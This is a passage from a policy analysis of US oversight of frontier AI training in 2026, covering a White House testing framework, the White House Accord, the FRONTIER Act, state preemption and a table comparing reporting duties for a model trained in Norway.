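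The White House finalized the framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). More than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked for its release (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). They argued in their letter that Congress needed to see the terms while writing its own rules for frontier AI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

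The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models it covers, who has access to its text, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for a developer that trains abroad, because the host country may also want to test the model. It is also unclear whether the terms include any questions about clusters or training runs.

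Keeping the cyber tests secret makes sense, since publishing them would help developers train models to pass and might reveal the NSA's capabilities, but secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify. Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Liu recommends that federally funded research centers review the assessments and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners.

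#### Is it really voluntary?

The order's text supports the view that the framework is voluntary. Trump wrote that nothing in the relevant section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Latham & Watkins calls the framework expressly voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service says it stops short of formal licensing.

Conner calls it a "de facto" licensing system. The best evidence I know of for this view is that, according to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that saw this happen to a competitor may not feel free to skip the review, especially if it wants federal contracts or export licenses. Secret terms add to the pressure because outsiders cannot tell whether the government is asking for more than the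 order allows.

Both views seem partly right to me, since a company that ignores the framework breaks no law but may have good reason to fear the consequences. The disagreement matters less for training abroad than it might seem, because even a strict license for releases would not cover a model that its developer never releases.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

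The Straits Times reports in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) that the commitments also include protection against AI systems gaining unauthorized access, and that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

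The Accord applies to the six companies because they signed it, whether or not they are training a model. Internal controls can cover a model long before release, and an auditor could examine a company's work in Norway as easily as its work in Texas. But press accounts don't mention any duty to report a training run or a cluster to the government. An auditor would be a useful second source only if it looked at training records and the government saw the results. Microsoft and Amazon, which own many of the clusters that developers rent, are not among the six.

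The White House is considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). For now, the closest thing to a federal reporting duty is the requirement to report security incidents that Curi and colleagues described in October. It might cover an intrusion at a foreign cluster, but it would not cover a training run that goes as planned.

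### Bills that would bring back mandatory reports

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. Two years earlier, Obernolte had criticized BIS for collecting AI reports under the Defense Production Act. The bill would give the Commerce Department a new legal basis for collecting reports, so the department would not have to connect them to the defense industry.

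The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained or started training a frontier model. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) puts the threshold at 10^26 operations, including later modifications. The bill does not limit the duty to US persons, so it could cover a foreign subsidiary or a Norwegian developer with American customers. This would narrow one of the main gaps in the 2024 proposal.

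The words "foreign commerce" might not extend the bill to everything a company does abroad. In *Morrison*, the Supreme Court said that a general reference to foreign commerce does not overcome the presumption against applying US law in other countries. A US company would probably still have to file reports, because it would prepare and send them in the United States. Congress could remove the doubt by adding that the duties apply wherever a developer trains its models.

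A large developer would need a current disclosure statement on file with the department before it could develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. A developer is large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, counting affiliates. The statement would list the company's names, main address, US offices, owners and contacts, as in New York. It would not list training runs, clusters or foreign offices.

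So under the bill, Commerce would learn which companies develop frontier models, but not what they are about to train. A new developer would also have at least 90 days to register after first qualifying as large. The San Francisco company could therefore finish its 58-day run in Norway before filing anything, if that was its first run of that size.

Later reports would be more useful. Large developers would have to send Commerce a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, or on another schedule it accepts. They would also have to report unauthorized access to model weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred, even if nobody was hurt. Under this bill, they would have to report the theft from the Norwegian cluster, which California's law doesn't require.

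The bill could also provide the independent check that the 2024 proposal lacked. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organization with access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the organization would send its findings to Commerce and the developer at the same time. It could compare the company's account with its training logs and power bills from Norway. Because the developer would choose the organization, the organization might hesitate to offend its client, but the government could revoke its license if it lost its independence.

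If Commerce learned that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could also suspend the model's development or internal use for up to 45 days. After a full written finding, the Secretary could extend the suspension for 90 days at a time. An order to a US company could stop work at its Norwegian cluster without US officials having to enter the site.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. After an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, one member wanted a committee vote that month and new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached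 the House floor by 17 September.

Other members of Congress have proposed narrower duties. In June, a House bill addressed reporting on models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). A September Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026).

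#### Disclosing AI's part in building new models

In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). A count of operations does not measure this use. Two companies might plan training runs of the same size, but if AI agents do most of the research at one of them, its next models may improve much faster.

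The proposal is also promising for unreleased models, because a company can use them to build its next model, as the San Francisco company does when its researchers use the Norwegian model. The company's duty to report would depend on the definition of a covered firm. It is unclear whether the proposal includes foreign subsidiaries or requires firms to report where training takes place.

### Could federal law override the state laws?

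Congress had not overridden the state laws as of early November, when Ziosi described California's work on SB 53. In December 2025 Trump signed the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but a president can't cancel a state law by order alone. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is only a proposal, so it doesn't override them either.

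Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan circulated a draft bill in June 2026 that would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but would leave general laws and rules on the use of AI in place. Its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

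For training abroad, the FRONTIER Act would be a good replacement for the state laws. Federal officials would receive the reports directly, and a developer could not avoid reporting by moving its staff out of a particular state. Blocking the state laws without a federal replacement would be much worse. The San Francisco company would then have no regular reporting duty for its Norwegian model, since the EU's duty probably would not apply.

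### Comparison with the 2024 proposed rule

None of these instruments expressly requires a developer to report where its cluster is, and the 2024 proposal did not guarantee that developers would report this. The table shows whether the cluster's location affects each duty.

| Instrument | Who is bound | Trigger | During training or near release | Does the cluster's location matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
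| 2024 proposed rule (never in force) | US companies with their foreign branches, and other covered U.S. persons | A run above 10^26 operations or a large cluster, including plans for the next six months | Before and during training | No |
| SB 53 (in force) | Developers with an implied link to California | Training above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Quarterly summaries on internal use, and a public report at release | Not expressly |
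| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of models with a link to New York | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement before development in New York | A cluster in New York creates a link, but so can staff there |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Developers that place models on the EU market | Training above 10^25 operations | Can apply during training if the developer plans to sell in the EU | No |
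| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Developers that choose to take part | Cyber ability above a classified threshold | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners, with earlier contact possible | Not in the order, and the framework's terms are unpublished |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Six companies | Signing the Accord | Continuing controls and audits, with no known duty to report training | Not in published accounts |
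| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers in interstate or foreign commerce | Training above 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger companies | Registration before development, then quarterly summaries and incident reports | Not expressly |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal | AI companies, with the exact scope unclear | Use of AI to develop new models | During development | Unclear |
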